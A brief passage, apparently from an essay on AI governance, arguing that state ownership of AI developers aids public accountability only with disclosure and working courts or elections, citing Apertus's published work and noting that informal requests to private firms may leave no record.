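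State ownership shows the public who is responsible only if the government discloses what it owns and decides, and the public can act on that information only if the country has working courts or elections. Apertus is unusually transparent because its developers published their work, which a private company could also do. But even a secretive state-owned company normally has budgets, appointments and ownership records that investigators may find later, whereas a telephone call asking a private company to delay a model may leave no record.
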